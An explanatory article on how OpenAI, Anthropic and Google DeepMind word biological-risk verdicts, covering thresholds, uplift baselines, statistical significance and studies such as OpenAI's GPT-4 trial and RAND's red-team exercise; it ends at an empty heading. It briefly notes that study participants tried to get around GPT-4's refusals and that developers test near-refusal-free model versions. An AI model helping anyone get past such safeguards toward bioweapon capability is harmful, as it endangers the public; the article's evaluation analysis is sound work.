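# Hedged wording in AI developers' biological risk verdicts and how readers interpreted it

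## What a biological risk verdict says and who writes it

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind usually publish a system card (some call it a "model card") with each new model. The card describes the company's tests and its conclusions about safety. The biological risk verdict is the sentence or two giving the developer's conclusion about whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Between 2023 and 2026, developers worded these verdicts using a small set of hedged phrases.

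A verdict has consequences because each developer's safety framework, a separate document, sets out the protections it promises at each level of dangerous capability. OpenAI calls its framework the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic calls its own the Responsible Scaling Policy. The first such policy dates from September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, the research organisation that introduced the concept, lists twelve developers with one. A system card covers a single release, while the framework stays in force across many and contains the definitions that the wording of each verdict depends on.

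Those definitions are capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer owes stronger protections. Many older industries set limits on risk itself. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite the American aviation rule that a failure preventing continued safe flight should be no likelier than one in a billion per flight hour. They consider such limits more principled, but they think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the main basis for decisions. They recommend using risk limits to help set capability thresholds and then deciding mainly by capability. A verdict therefore addresses what a model could enable a person to do, without estimating how many people will try.

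### Novices with known agents, experts with novel ones

The lower threshold concerns people with basic training and weapons that already exist. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls it High, and a model reaches it by giving "novice" actors "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI uses "novice" to mean anyone with a basic relevant technical background, not any member of the public. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) similarly gives an undergraduate science or engineering degree as its example of a basic technical background.

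The upper threshold concerns expert teams and novel, more destructive weapons. A model meets OpenAI's version, Critical, if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to tools and equipment, it completes the full production cycle of a threat without human intervention. Anthropic's version describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs that could use the model instead of recruiting a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred. It concerns harm at least on the scale of COVID-19.

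A model that supplies what every trained virologist knows helps a student a great deal but not a virologist, so it mainly increases the number of people who could attempt an attack. Help at the edge of the science affects how bad the worst attack could be. OpenAI therefore links High to more frequent attacks with known agents, and Critical to a possible death toll in the millions. It requires safeguards before releasing a High model, and at Critical it commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

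| Developer | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Critical |
| Anthropic, 2025 | CBRN-3 (the trigger for its "ASL-3" protections) | CBRN-4 |
| Anthropic, 2026 | CB-1, non-novel weapons | CB-2, novel weapons |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN uplift level 1 | no equivalent |

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and ASL for AI Safety Level. The rows match only roughly. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the three companies' texts and finds overlap at the lower threshold, which it calls "only textual", and much less at the upper one. Google DeepMind's threshold sorts people by resources rather than training, covering "low to medium resourced actors", and requires additional expected harm at severe scale. In April 2026 the company added a level below that one for attacks that would do significant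 but not severe harm (Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, 2026).

Readers of old system cards need to take the most care with Anthropic's threshold names. According to the version history on its website (Anthropic, 2026), the company added the threshold for state-level weapons programmes in March 2025, rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and revised the novel-weapons threshold again that May. The May revision changed the test from whether a model could "significantly help" threat actors such as moderately resourced, expert-backed teams to whether it could stand in for scarce specialists. A novel-weapons verdict from April 2026 therefore applies a different test from one issued in June.

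### Uplift and its baseline

Developers use "uplift" to mean how much better a person performs with a model than the same person could with existing resources such as the internet. Its size therefore depends on the baseline the developer uses for comparison.

In an invented example, a biology graduate working through a ten-step laboratory plan gets three steps right with textbooks and a search engine, six with last year's AI model, and seven with the new one. The new model's uplift is four steps compared with a world without AI, but only one compared with everything else available on release day. Both figures are correct, and they could easily support opposite verdicts.

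Developers compare their models against different baselines. OpenAI uses unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Anthropic's 2025 threshold used the online resources of 2023 and assumed that the attacker had funding and up to a year. For novel weapons, the baseline in its 2026 policy is a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI, and Amazon's is other publicly available research or tools.

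*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* treats the choice of baseline as an open question. The issue brief comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include all of these companies. Without a fixed year as the baseline, a developer could release a series of models that each add a single step to the last, and never find large uplift even as the total grows. But as other tools improve, a developer that uses a fixed year may report large uplift for help that anyone can already get elsewhere, and that result would be little guide to the difference the new release makes.

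### The five parts of a verdict

Any verdict, however short, makes or assumes a claim on five points:

1. who is helped
2. to do what
3. compared with what
4. by how much
5. with what certainty

Suppose a developer wrote: "Our tests suggest that the model does not give people with basic biology training significantly more help in producing a known pathogen than the internet does." This verdict covers people with basic biology training but not experts, and producing a known pathogen but not inventing a new one or releasing it. It compares the model with the internet, without giving a year or making clear whether "the internet" includes other AI models. It puts no number on "significantly more". "Our tests suggest" also expresses much less certainty than "we are confident that".

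A quick reader might miss that the sentence rules out only significant extra help. It would still be true of a model that gave some extra help, as long as the developer didn't count that help as significant.

Real verdicts are often shorter, because the developer leaves most of the parts to its safety framework. In November 2025, for example, Google DeepMind assessed Gemini 3 Pro as not reaching CBRN uplift level 1. Readers have to look up the threshold to find out who, what, compared with what and how much, and even there the amount is only "uplift" that leads to additional expected harm at severe scale. A verdict mainly adds the fifth part, how certain the developer is that the model is above or below the threshold.

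### Why every verdict rests on proxies

The direct way to test whether a model helps people carry out a biological attack would be to give one group of volunteers the model and a similar group only the baseline tools, ask both to build and release a biological weapon, and count the successes. That experiment would be a crime and could kill people, so developers measure substitutes instead.

OpenAI divides making a biological weapon into five stages (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release) and has specialists write tests on them, including questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. It first runs automated tests, which it says "measure proxies", and sets in advance the score on each that would indicate the model may have crossed the risk threshold. If the results are unclear, slower studies can follow, in which experts probe the model by hand, outside assessors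 examine it, or participants do practical laboratory work.

Proxies can overstate or understate the risk. A model may answer questions well and still leave a novice stuck because, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, information does not supply a laboratory or dangerous materials. But OpenAI regards any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", since users may later find better ways to draw ability out of the same model. To get closer to the model's full ability, OpenAI tests versions that almost never refuse a request.

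No formula turns the scores into a verdict. Anterola and colleagues tried to work towards one with a model in which the expected yearly harm from one route of attack is N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and h the harm from a success. AI's contribution is the total with AI minus the total without it. They could fill in illustrative numbers for cyberattacks, but they found the public evidence on biology too thin to support a numerical threshold. Even a very good laboratory study of novices helps estimate only P, and only for the part of the task that participants can safely attempt. Developers therefore rely partly on judgment. OpenAI writes of "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

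### Burden of proof, false alarms and missed dangers

Indirect evidence is often not enough to show either that a model is dangerous or that it isn't. The burden of proof then determines which conclusion the developer assumes until there is evidence for the other. Criminal courts, for example, presume that a defendant is innocent, but drug regulators don't presume that a new medicine is safe.

Safety frameworks differ in how they treat doubt. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model could keep the basic protections only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, so doubt close to a threshold counted against the model. OpenAI lets its reviewers conclude that a model is not High if the automated tests stay below their warning scores, so the absence of a warning carries more weight. Anthropic's 2026 policy recommends that a developer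 "make a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. But that argument concerns risk once safeguards are in place, and Anthropic says it cannot unconditionally commit to following this industry-wide recommendation alone.

A rule-out is a finding strong enough for a developer to conclude that a model is below a threshold. A precautionary verdict is a decision to apply a threshold's protections without concluding that the model has crossed it. Anthropic made this decision for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

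Wherever the burden lies, a developer can raise a false alarm by treating a harmless model as dangerous, or miss a danger by treating a dangerous model as harmless. OpenAI says it wants tests with "high precision and high recall", which measure how well a test avoids these two errors. Suppose four of ten models are dangerous, and a test flags five models, three of them correctly. Its precision is three in five, because two of the five flagged models are false alarms. Its recall is three in four, because it missed one of the four dangerous models. Lowering the score that triggers a warning might catch the fourth dangerous model but also flag more harmless ones.

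Missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm. A false alarm leads to spending on needless safeguards and to refusals for legitimate biologists, while a missed danger puts a dangerous ability on general release without protection. Google DeepMind errs towards caution by setting "alert thresholds" that should be triggered before a model reaches the actual danger threshold. Nobody knows how often any developer's biology tests err in either direction, because finding out would require knowing which models are truly dangerous, and the experiment that would establish that is forbidden.

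### Who decides, and what outsiders can see

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each write the verdicts on models they hope to sell. At OpenAI, staff compile the test results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's own leaders. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper study. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations on safeguards, and a committee of the board oversees the process. At Anthropic, internal experts draft a periodic Risk Report that covers all the company's public models and is separate from the system card for each release. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination on the report and inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Google DeepMind refers to "the appropriate governance function" but does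 not identify it. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the governance section "thin", which seems fair.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks at the company at the end of July 2026. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety. In August, OpenAI was also rewriting its safety framework, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The old thresholds still applied on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first Critical designation, which was for cybersecurity rather than biology.

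Outsiders see only part of the evidence behind a verdict. Some of the secrecy is hard to object to, because a full account of which weapons questions a model answered well, and how, would help an attacker. Other reasons are commercial or legal. OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarise results to protect safety or intellectual property. Anthropic also cites legal duties and personal privacy, and promises to disclose the existence of each redaction and, where it can, briefly justify it. Readers still cannot rerun the tests. Anterola and colleagues note that companies often rely on private, internal tests, which makes it difficult for anyone else to check whether a model has crossed a threshold.

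Companies mostly decide for themselves whether to seek outside review. OpenAI brings in third-party testers when it judges that a release warrants deeper study and suitable testers are available. Anthropic's policy requires a full external review of a Risk Report if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model past the threshold for automating AI research. A worrying result in biology does not trigger one, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at any time. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would begin on-site work at the company. Their stated subjects are alignment, safeguards and monitoring, and do not include biological capability.

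## "Significant increase": a statistical result and a judgment of size

A developer that reports "no significant increase" in risk could be using "significant" in its everyday sense, large enough to matter, or in its statistical sense. A statistically significant increase is one that chance alone would rarely produce, whatever its size. To test for this, researchers calculate the p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one they observed if the model had no effect. They usually call the result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

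Whether an increase is statistically significant depends on the number of people tested as well as the size of the increase. A trial of 100,000 people could show almost beyond doubt that a model raises scores by a twentieth of a point on a ten-point scale, which is too little to worry about. A trial of ten people could find a gain of two points that might still plausibly be due to luck. The researchers could then truthfully report "no statistically significant increase", a result that is more likely in a smaller trial even if the model helps just as much. If someone drops the word "statistically", readers will think the researchers found the help to be small, when the trial was too small to tell.

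### OpenAI's study of GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an experiment on whether GPT-4, a large language model (LLM), gave people better access to dangerous biological information than the internet alone. OpenAI recruited 50 experts with biology PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4, making four subgroups of 25. Each person had up to five hours for five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, from ideation to release. The experts with GPT-4 used a research version that answered dangerous questions directly. The students with GPT-4 used the standard version, and some spent a good deal of time trying to get around its refusals.

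Graders who didn't know which tools a participant had used marked each answer out of 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how hard participants found it. Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. Completeness scores were 0.82 and 0.41 points higher, respectively, though OpenAI suspected that some of this difference came from the length of model-written answers. OpenAI saw no trend in innovation and no time savings.

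None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons. Without a correction, a 5% threshold means that about one in twenty comparisons of things that don't differ will appear significant by chance. A researcher who makes 50 such comparisons independently has a 92% chance of at least one "significant" result. OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. It didn't state the number it used, but it tested five measures on five tasks for two groups, which makes 50 comparisons. Dividing by 50 would lower the threshold to 0.1%.

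In a footnote, OpenAI added that the difference would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy, and so made no correction for multiple comparisons. It didn't specify whether it meant the experts, the students or both. The gain in points is the same with or without the correction, but whether it is called significant depends on how many outcomes the analyst counts.

OpenAI summarised the result as "at most a mild uplift in biological threat creation accuracy". "At most" sounds like an upper limit, which would normally come from the top of a confidence interval (the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data), but OpenAI's summary gives only the average gains. The company then called the uplift "not large enough to be conclusive". This describes uncertainty in terms of size, although the same 0.88-point uplift could have been conclusive with more participants.

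OpenAI also had no standard for what counts as mild. When it treated a score of 8 out of 10 as the point of concern, more people with GPT-4 reached it on almost every question, though the differences were again not statistically significant. It conceded that converting such results into a risk threshold "turns out to be difficult". In its discussion, OpenAI was less reassuring than in the headline summary, and interpreted the results as a sign that the research version of GPT-4 may increase experts' access to information about biological threats. The press mostly reported the summary, as in the Semafor headline *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says* (Anders, 2024).

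OpenAI also wrote that many modern statistical methods aim to minimise false positives, whereas false negatives are "potentially much more costly" in evaluating model risk. A Bonferroni correction reduces false positives but makes a real increase in risk easier to miss, which is the wrong trade-off for OpenAI's test, since it was meant to serve as a tripwire.

### How large an effect could it have missed?

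Power is the probability that a study will give a significant result when the effect is real. It depends on the size of the effect, which statisticians measure in standard deviations. A standard deviation is the typical spread of scores within a group. The calculation below is for two groups of 25 people.

1. The gap between the two averages varies by chance with a standard error of √(2/25), or about 0.28 standard deviations.
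2. A one-sided test at 5% calls a gap significant when it exceeds 1.645 standard errors, or 0.47 standard deviations.
3. A true effect of exactly that size would pass only half the time, because luck is as likely to shrink the observed gap as to enlarge it. For 80% power the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher: (1.645 + 0.84) × 0.28 ≈ 0.7 standard deviations.
4. With the line at 0.1%, after correcting for 50 comparisons, the gap has to exceed 3.09 standard errors. The effect needed for 80% power becomes (3.09 + 0.84) × 0.28 ≈ 1.1 standard deviations.

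| True effect, in standard deviations | Chance of a significant result, one test at 5% | Chance after correcting for 50 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 28% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 9% |
| 0.7 | 80% | 27% |
| 1.1 | 99% | 79% |

Assuming scores had a standard deviation of two points, the corrected test would reliably detect only gains of at least about 2.2 points out of 10 on a single task. OpenAI acknowledged that its sample size allowed "only very large effect sizes to be detected". A statistically non-significant result was therefore likely whether GPT-4 gave no help or a moderate amount.

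The same arithmetic explains how total accuracy could reach significance when no single task did. Suppose the model raised every expert score by 0.88 points, again with a standard deviation of two. On one task, that gain is about 1.6 standard errors, just short of significance even without a correction. Averaging each person's five scores reduces the random variation. If the scores are only modestly correlated, for example at 0.3, the same gain is 2.3 standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.01.

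### Marcus's objection and the case for OpenAI

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, argued in February 2024 that OpenAI had used the wrong test. He wrote that Bonferroni corrections guard against fishing expeditions, in which a researcher with no clear hypothesis tries many comparisons and reports the one that worked. In his view, OpenAI had an obvious question from the start, which was whether access to the model makes people more accurate. A simple test of total accuracy answers that question, and the answer was yes according to OpenAI's own footnote. Marcus added that failing to find a significant difference can't prove there is none, especially with 25 people per group.

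He also drew on the 8-out-of-10 results. On each of the five tasks, more experts reached that score with GPT-4 than without it, which would happen once in 32 times if each task were a coin toss. On the formulation task, four of 25 experts succeeded with the model, against one of 25 without it. These points are weaker. The same 50 people did all five tasks, so a few unusually able experts in one group would raise that group's results on every task. The fourfold difference on the formulation task rests on five people. A one-sided Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.17, and picking that task out of several is a little like the fishing Marcus describes.

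The best defence of OpenAI is that it did make dozens of comparisons, and an analyst who settles on total accuracy only after seeing the results has chosen the test that worked. Marcus himself wanted a larger repeat with a single test registered in advance. OpenAI also published the footnote that its critics relied on. A forum post, *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*, adds that although the study couldn't detect small effects, it did show that models lacked a strong one. That is fair if "strong" means more than about one standard deviation, but the post's text doesn't support the "no effect" in its title.

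Marcus has the stronger argument about the test, at least for the main question, but it doesn't change the size of the effect. If total accuracy is the right measure, the study gives reasonable evidence that GPT-4 helped people somewhat with written tasks, and "mild uplift" could still describe that help. Marcus replies that even a tiny effect could be disastrous in this field, since one malicious expert who succeeds because of it would be enough. That may be right, but it is a claim about how much help is too much, which a p-value can't settle.

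### How RAND's wording moved

A week before OpenAI's study came out, the American research institute RAND published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). In its experiment, 12 teams of three researchers played attackers for seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per person. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, and two teams had the internet and one of two unnamed chatbots from summer 2023. Eight specialists scored the written plans from 1 to 9 for biological and operational feasibility, and RAND combined the two scores into a viability score.

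Plans made with a chatbot averaged 3.30 and plans made without one averaged 3.52, a difference of −0.22 with a p-value of 0.64. The report gives no confidence interval, but its other figures imply a standard error of about 0.45 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly −1.2 to +0.8. Even an increase of 0.8 would have raised the average only to about 4.3, which still means multiple flaws on RAND's scale. The data therefore give some evidence that the chatbots didn't bring typical plans close to workable.

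The results can't show that the chatbots gave no help. Mouton and colleagues estimated that the smallest change they could detect was about one point. An observed gap had to be roughly that large to count as significant, so they would have missed a true difference of that size about half the time. One of the chatbots also refused many detailed questions, so the result partly reflects its safeguards.

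RAND described this one result in several ways:

- Mouton and colleagues found "no statistically significant difference" in the viability of the plans.
- Elsewhere in the report they suggested that LLMs "do not substantially increase the risks" of attack planning.
- Their conclusion was that existing LLMs "do not meaningfully increase the viability" of such planning.
- The abstract from RAND reads: "did not measurably change the risk of such an attack".
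- Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quotes a conclusion that LLMs "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack".

The first wording reports the result of a statistical test, but "substantially" and "meaningfully" turn it into a judgment of size, and the version Walsh quotes has no qualifier. The subject also shifts from the quality of written plans to the risk of an attack, although none of the teams tried any laboratory work. Walsh thought that both RAND and OpenAI may have overstated their results in this way, and pointed out that the same differences in score could have been statistically significant with many more participants. OpenAI also overstated RAND's result when it summarised the study as concluding that LLMs "do not increase information access at this time", since Mouton and colleagues had written that their results "do not and could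 not disprove the existence of risk".

In December 2025 RAND published a paper with nearly the opposite title, Brent and McKelvey's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. The two papers don't strictly conflict, because the later one concerns newer models and argues partly from a historical case. But its title doesn't qualify "increase" either, so the word could mean a gain of any size.

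### The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models

Both 2024 studies scored written answers. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models help beginners do physical laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The five tasks used harmless materials to imitate the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure, fixed in advance, was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

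Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible both with models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters and with models multiplying it by more than two and a half, so it could support opposite-sounding verdicts.

The trial was much larger than OpenAI's but still too small to answer its main question. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, which would have given the trial a 90% chance of a significant result. Far fewer people succeeded than expected. At the observed rate, a doubling of the odds of success would have produced a significant result only 36% of the time, and a tripling 73% of the time.

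People with models did better on most of the other measures. In cell culture, 68.8% of them succeeded, against 55.3% of those without models (p = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was slightly wider and the p-value fell to 0.025. Unlike OpenAI, Hong and colleagues didn't correct for testing several tasks, because they said each task measured a separate skill and a correction would be "overly conservative". A Bonferroni correction for the four individual tasks would have lowered the significance threshold to 0.0125, so even the second result would not have been significant. When they pooled all the tasks in an analysis devised after the fact, they estimated that models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive.

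The researchers concluded that models "did not substantially increase" the share of beginners who finished complex laboratory work, though people with models did modestly better overall. For a typical single task, the upper figure of 2.62 gives "substantially" a definite meaning that readers can accept or dispute. For the full sequence, nine successes among 153 people are too few to support any claim about the size of the effect. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the organisation that ran the trial, kept to the phrase "statistically significant advantage" and mentioned the positive trend. The news site Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reported the result as "LLMs didn't significantly help". Anthropic has also used the phrase "significantly help" in its thresholds for a dangerous amount of assistance.

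*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a statistically significant effect on computer-based tasks. Novices had up to 13 hours to work on biology problems, and those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The whole interval lies well above 1, so models clearly helped. This doesn't show how much they would help with weapons, because answering biology problems is easier than making cells grow. Laboratory trials may not settle that question either. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, which draws on the Active Site trial, acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate real-world effects.

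### Showing that an effect is small

Researchers can test directly whether an increase is small, which is what "no significant increase" seems to mean. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend equivalence testing. Before the study begins, researchers name the smallest effect that would worry them, and they may call the effect small only if the data rule out anything that large. A vague or underpowered study can't support that conclusion, so whoever wants to call the model safe must provide the evidence.

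OpenAI's result would have had difficulty meeting this rule. If the company had set its limit at a one-point gain in accuracy, the 0.88-point gain observed among experts would have been only 0.12 points below it, leaving little room for error. Whether the wet-lab trial passes depends on the limit. Its pooled range stops at 2.62, well below the fivefold improvement that Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of the smallest effect of concern, but above a twofold limit. Choosing a limit requires a judgment about how dangerous an improvement of that size would be. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated a fivefold improvement in a future trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, and on that view a fivefold limit would be lax.

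Vaccaro and colleagues also want studies large enough for 95% power, and they warn that strict corrections such as Bonferroni "can hide real risks". They recommend publishing both corrected and uncorrected p-values, along with the full intervals. Detecting an effect of half a standard deviation with 95% power, using a single one-sided test, requires about 87 people in each cell, compared with OpenAI's 25.

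In Amazon's *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) count uplift as "material" only if it is both statistically significant and of meaningful magnitude. In their study of non-experts writing attack plans, they confirmed material uplift for radiological weapons but not for biological ones. Requiring both conditions makes sense for a positive finding because it screens out flukes and trivial gains. "No material uplift" is harder to interpret, because it could mean either that a precise study found almost no effect or that a study found a large effect but had too few participants to rule out chance.

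## "Meaningful uplift": how much help would count

Once a trial has measured how much a model helps, someone still has to decide whether that amount matters. OpenAI and Anthropic use qualifying words to set their thresholds. OpenAI's lower threshold requires "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices. Anthropic's covers a model that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, and its 2025 upper threshold covered one that could "substantially uplift" moderately resourced state programmes. Google DeepMind's CBRN threshold has no such qualifier and requires only additional expected harm at severe scale. Its threshold for cyberattacks, which Anterola and colleagues quote, requires "sufficient uplift", meaning enough to produce that harm.

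None of these thresholds gives a number for how much help counts, or ranks "significant" above or below "meaningful". Anthropic treats the two words as synonyms. In September 2026 it released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 for the public and Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for vetted users. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair describes the lower threshold as the point where a model "could meaningfully help" someone with a basic technical background "synthesize a known weapon". The full definition says "significantly help" and requires help to "create/obtain and deploy" weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The two versions therefore differ in the task as well as the adverb, since synthesising a weapon is only part of deploying one.

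The choice between "and" and "or" can change a threshold more than an adverb like "significantly" does. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) defines the threshold in a footnote as the ability to "significantly assist" people in "obtaining, producing, or deploying" weapons, but its main text uses "create/obtain and deploy". A model that helped with production but not with release would qualify under the footnote's wording but might not under the main text's.

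### Relative and absolute uplift

Even a numerical claim such as "twice as likely to succeed" can describe very different amounts of danger. An attack has several stages, and a person who fails at any of them fails altogether. Anterola and colleagues model the chance that such an attack succeeds as the chance of passing the first stage, multiplied by the chance of passing the second after passing the first, and so on.

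In an invented example, an attack has three stages, which a novice passes with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. The overall chance of success is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005, or 0.5%. A model that raises the first probability to 0.9 raises the overall chance to 0.9%. Relative uplift, the new chance divided by the old one, is 1.8. Absolute uplift, the new chance minus the old one, is 0.4 percentage points.

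| What the model improves | Overall success | Relative uplift | Absolute uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5% | none | none |
| The easy stage, from 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.9% | 1.8× | 0.4 points |
| One hard stage, from 0.1 to 0.5 | 2.5% | 5× | 2 points |
| Both hard stages, from 0.1 to 0.5 | 12.5% | 25× | 12 points |

If novices were certain to pass the two later stages, the same improvement in the first would take them from 50% to 90%. The relative uplift would still be 1.8, but the absolute uplift would be a hundred times larger. The table also shows that it matters which stage a developer tests, because even perfect help with a stage that people already pass half the time can only double their overall chance.

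OpenAI's wording suggests the absolute reading, because the assistance has to "enable" novices to create a threat, and a novice who still fails 99.1% of the time can hardly be said to have been enabled. The word "counterfactual" adds a relative condition, since help doesn't count if the person could have succeeded without it. Anthropic's "significantly help" can be read either way, because almost doubling someone's chance of success is arguably significant help even if they will still almost certainly fail.

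Google DeepMind's wording is also absolute, but it refers to harm rather than success. An extra 0.4 percentage points means one more successful attack for every 250 attempts, which could be severe if each success killed thousands of people and negligible if hardly anyone tried. Anterola and colleagues similarly argue that, under the companies' cyber thresholds, the same ability could put a model at OpenAI's High level without triggering Google DeepMind's threshold.

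### OpenAI's verdict on o1-preview

OpenAI applied the phrase "meaningfully improved assistance" to o1-preview when it released the model in September 2024. Its framework at the time used the phrase at two levels. A model was Medium risk if such assistance made existing experts better able to create a known threat, and High risk if it enabled anyone with basic training, such as an introductory university biology course, to create one. OpenAI found that o1-preview was significantly more useful than Google to trained experts planning an attack, and raised the model's rating from Low to Medium. It concluded that the model did not provide meaningfully improved assistance to novices, because creating a threat "requires hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace".

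That conclusion mattered because OpenAI had promised no special protections for a model rated Medium, but would have had to hold back one rated High until safeguards reduced the risk.

Luca Righetti, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence in October 2024, argued that OpenAI's published tests did not establish its verdict on o1-preview. OpenAI was developing practical laboratory tests with Los Alamos National Laboratory but released the model before finishing them, and relied on three multiple-choice tests instead. He reasoned that such a test supports a verdict of "no meaningful help" only if it is clearly easier than helping a novice in the laboratory and the model clearly fails it. He concluded that none of the three met both conditions.

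ProtocolQA tests whether a model can find the errors or missing details in laboratory instructions. Righetti considered it easier than real laboratory work, so a clear failure would have been solid evidence that the model could not help much with that work. But the final version of o1-preview scored 81%, and human experts using Google had scored about 79%. OpenAI had not mentioned the experts' result.

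The biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific wrote the next test, which covers tacit knowledge, the practical know-how missing from published papers. A near-final version of o1-preview scored 69.1%, against 66.7% for the older GPT-4o. OpenAI gave no score for experts, so readers could not tell whether 69.1% was a failure. Righetti suggested that the model might already match experts, because difficult multiple-choice tests often contain faulty questions. That is possible, but he had no data on this test.

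Only Cloning Scenarios, a set of puzzles about cutting and joining DNA, showed a clear gap. The near-final model scored 39.4%, roughly halfway between guessing (20%) and experts (60%). The test has only 41 questions, but the standard error of the model's score is about eight points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The other condition fails, however, because a model could do badly on these puzzles and still be very useful to a beginner. Experts need specialised software and 10 to 60 minutes for each question, and some weapons involve no cloning of this kind.

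Righetti added that a novice working with a model may do much better than the model alone. On an earlier OpenAI test, novices scored 20–30% with the internet and 50–70% with GPT-4o, although GPT-4o by itself seems to have scored about zero. He acknowledged that OpenAI might have changed the questions between those two results. He also reported contrary evidence from the US AI Safety Institute, which gave o1-preview and other models DNA software and saw "no clear effect" on their cloning scores.

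He concluded only that he could not tell whether o1-preview met the definition of High, and he doubted that OpenAI could either. OpenAI could answer that its verdict rested mainly on the premise about hands-on skills. If the laboratory stages are the hard ones, as in the invented attack above, a model can do well on written questions yet barely change the overall chance of success. The trial by Hong and colleagues later gave this premise some support, since beginners with newer models than o1-preview completed the core laboratory tasks no more often than beginners without them.

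Later work makes it harder to apply the premise to stronger models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) examined transcripts from the same trial and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice. Lack of practical skill was therefore not the only barrier, and more accurate models could remove part of the problem without supplying that skill. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, by Jia, Bostock and Mak, argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. OpenAI's conclusion about o1-preview was probably correct, but its tests didn't show it, as Righetti pointed out.

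Developers can now rarely use the kind of evidence he asked for, because models seldom fail the easier tests. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, most of the publicly described multiple-choice tests have saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them. By November 2025, Anthropic was reporting scores of 90.7% on ProtocolQA and 75.8% on Cloning Scenarios for Claude Opus 4.5, both above the human baseline. A developer who wants to argue that a model's help falls short of meaningful now has to measure how well people perform when they use it.

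### Anthropic's attempt at a number

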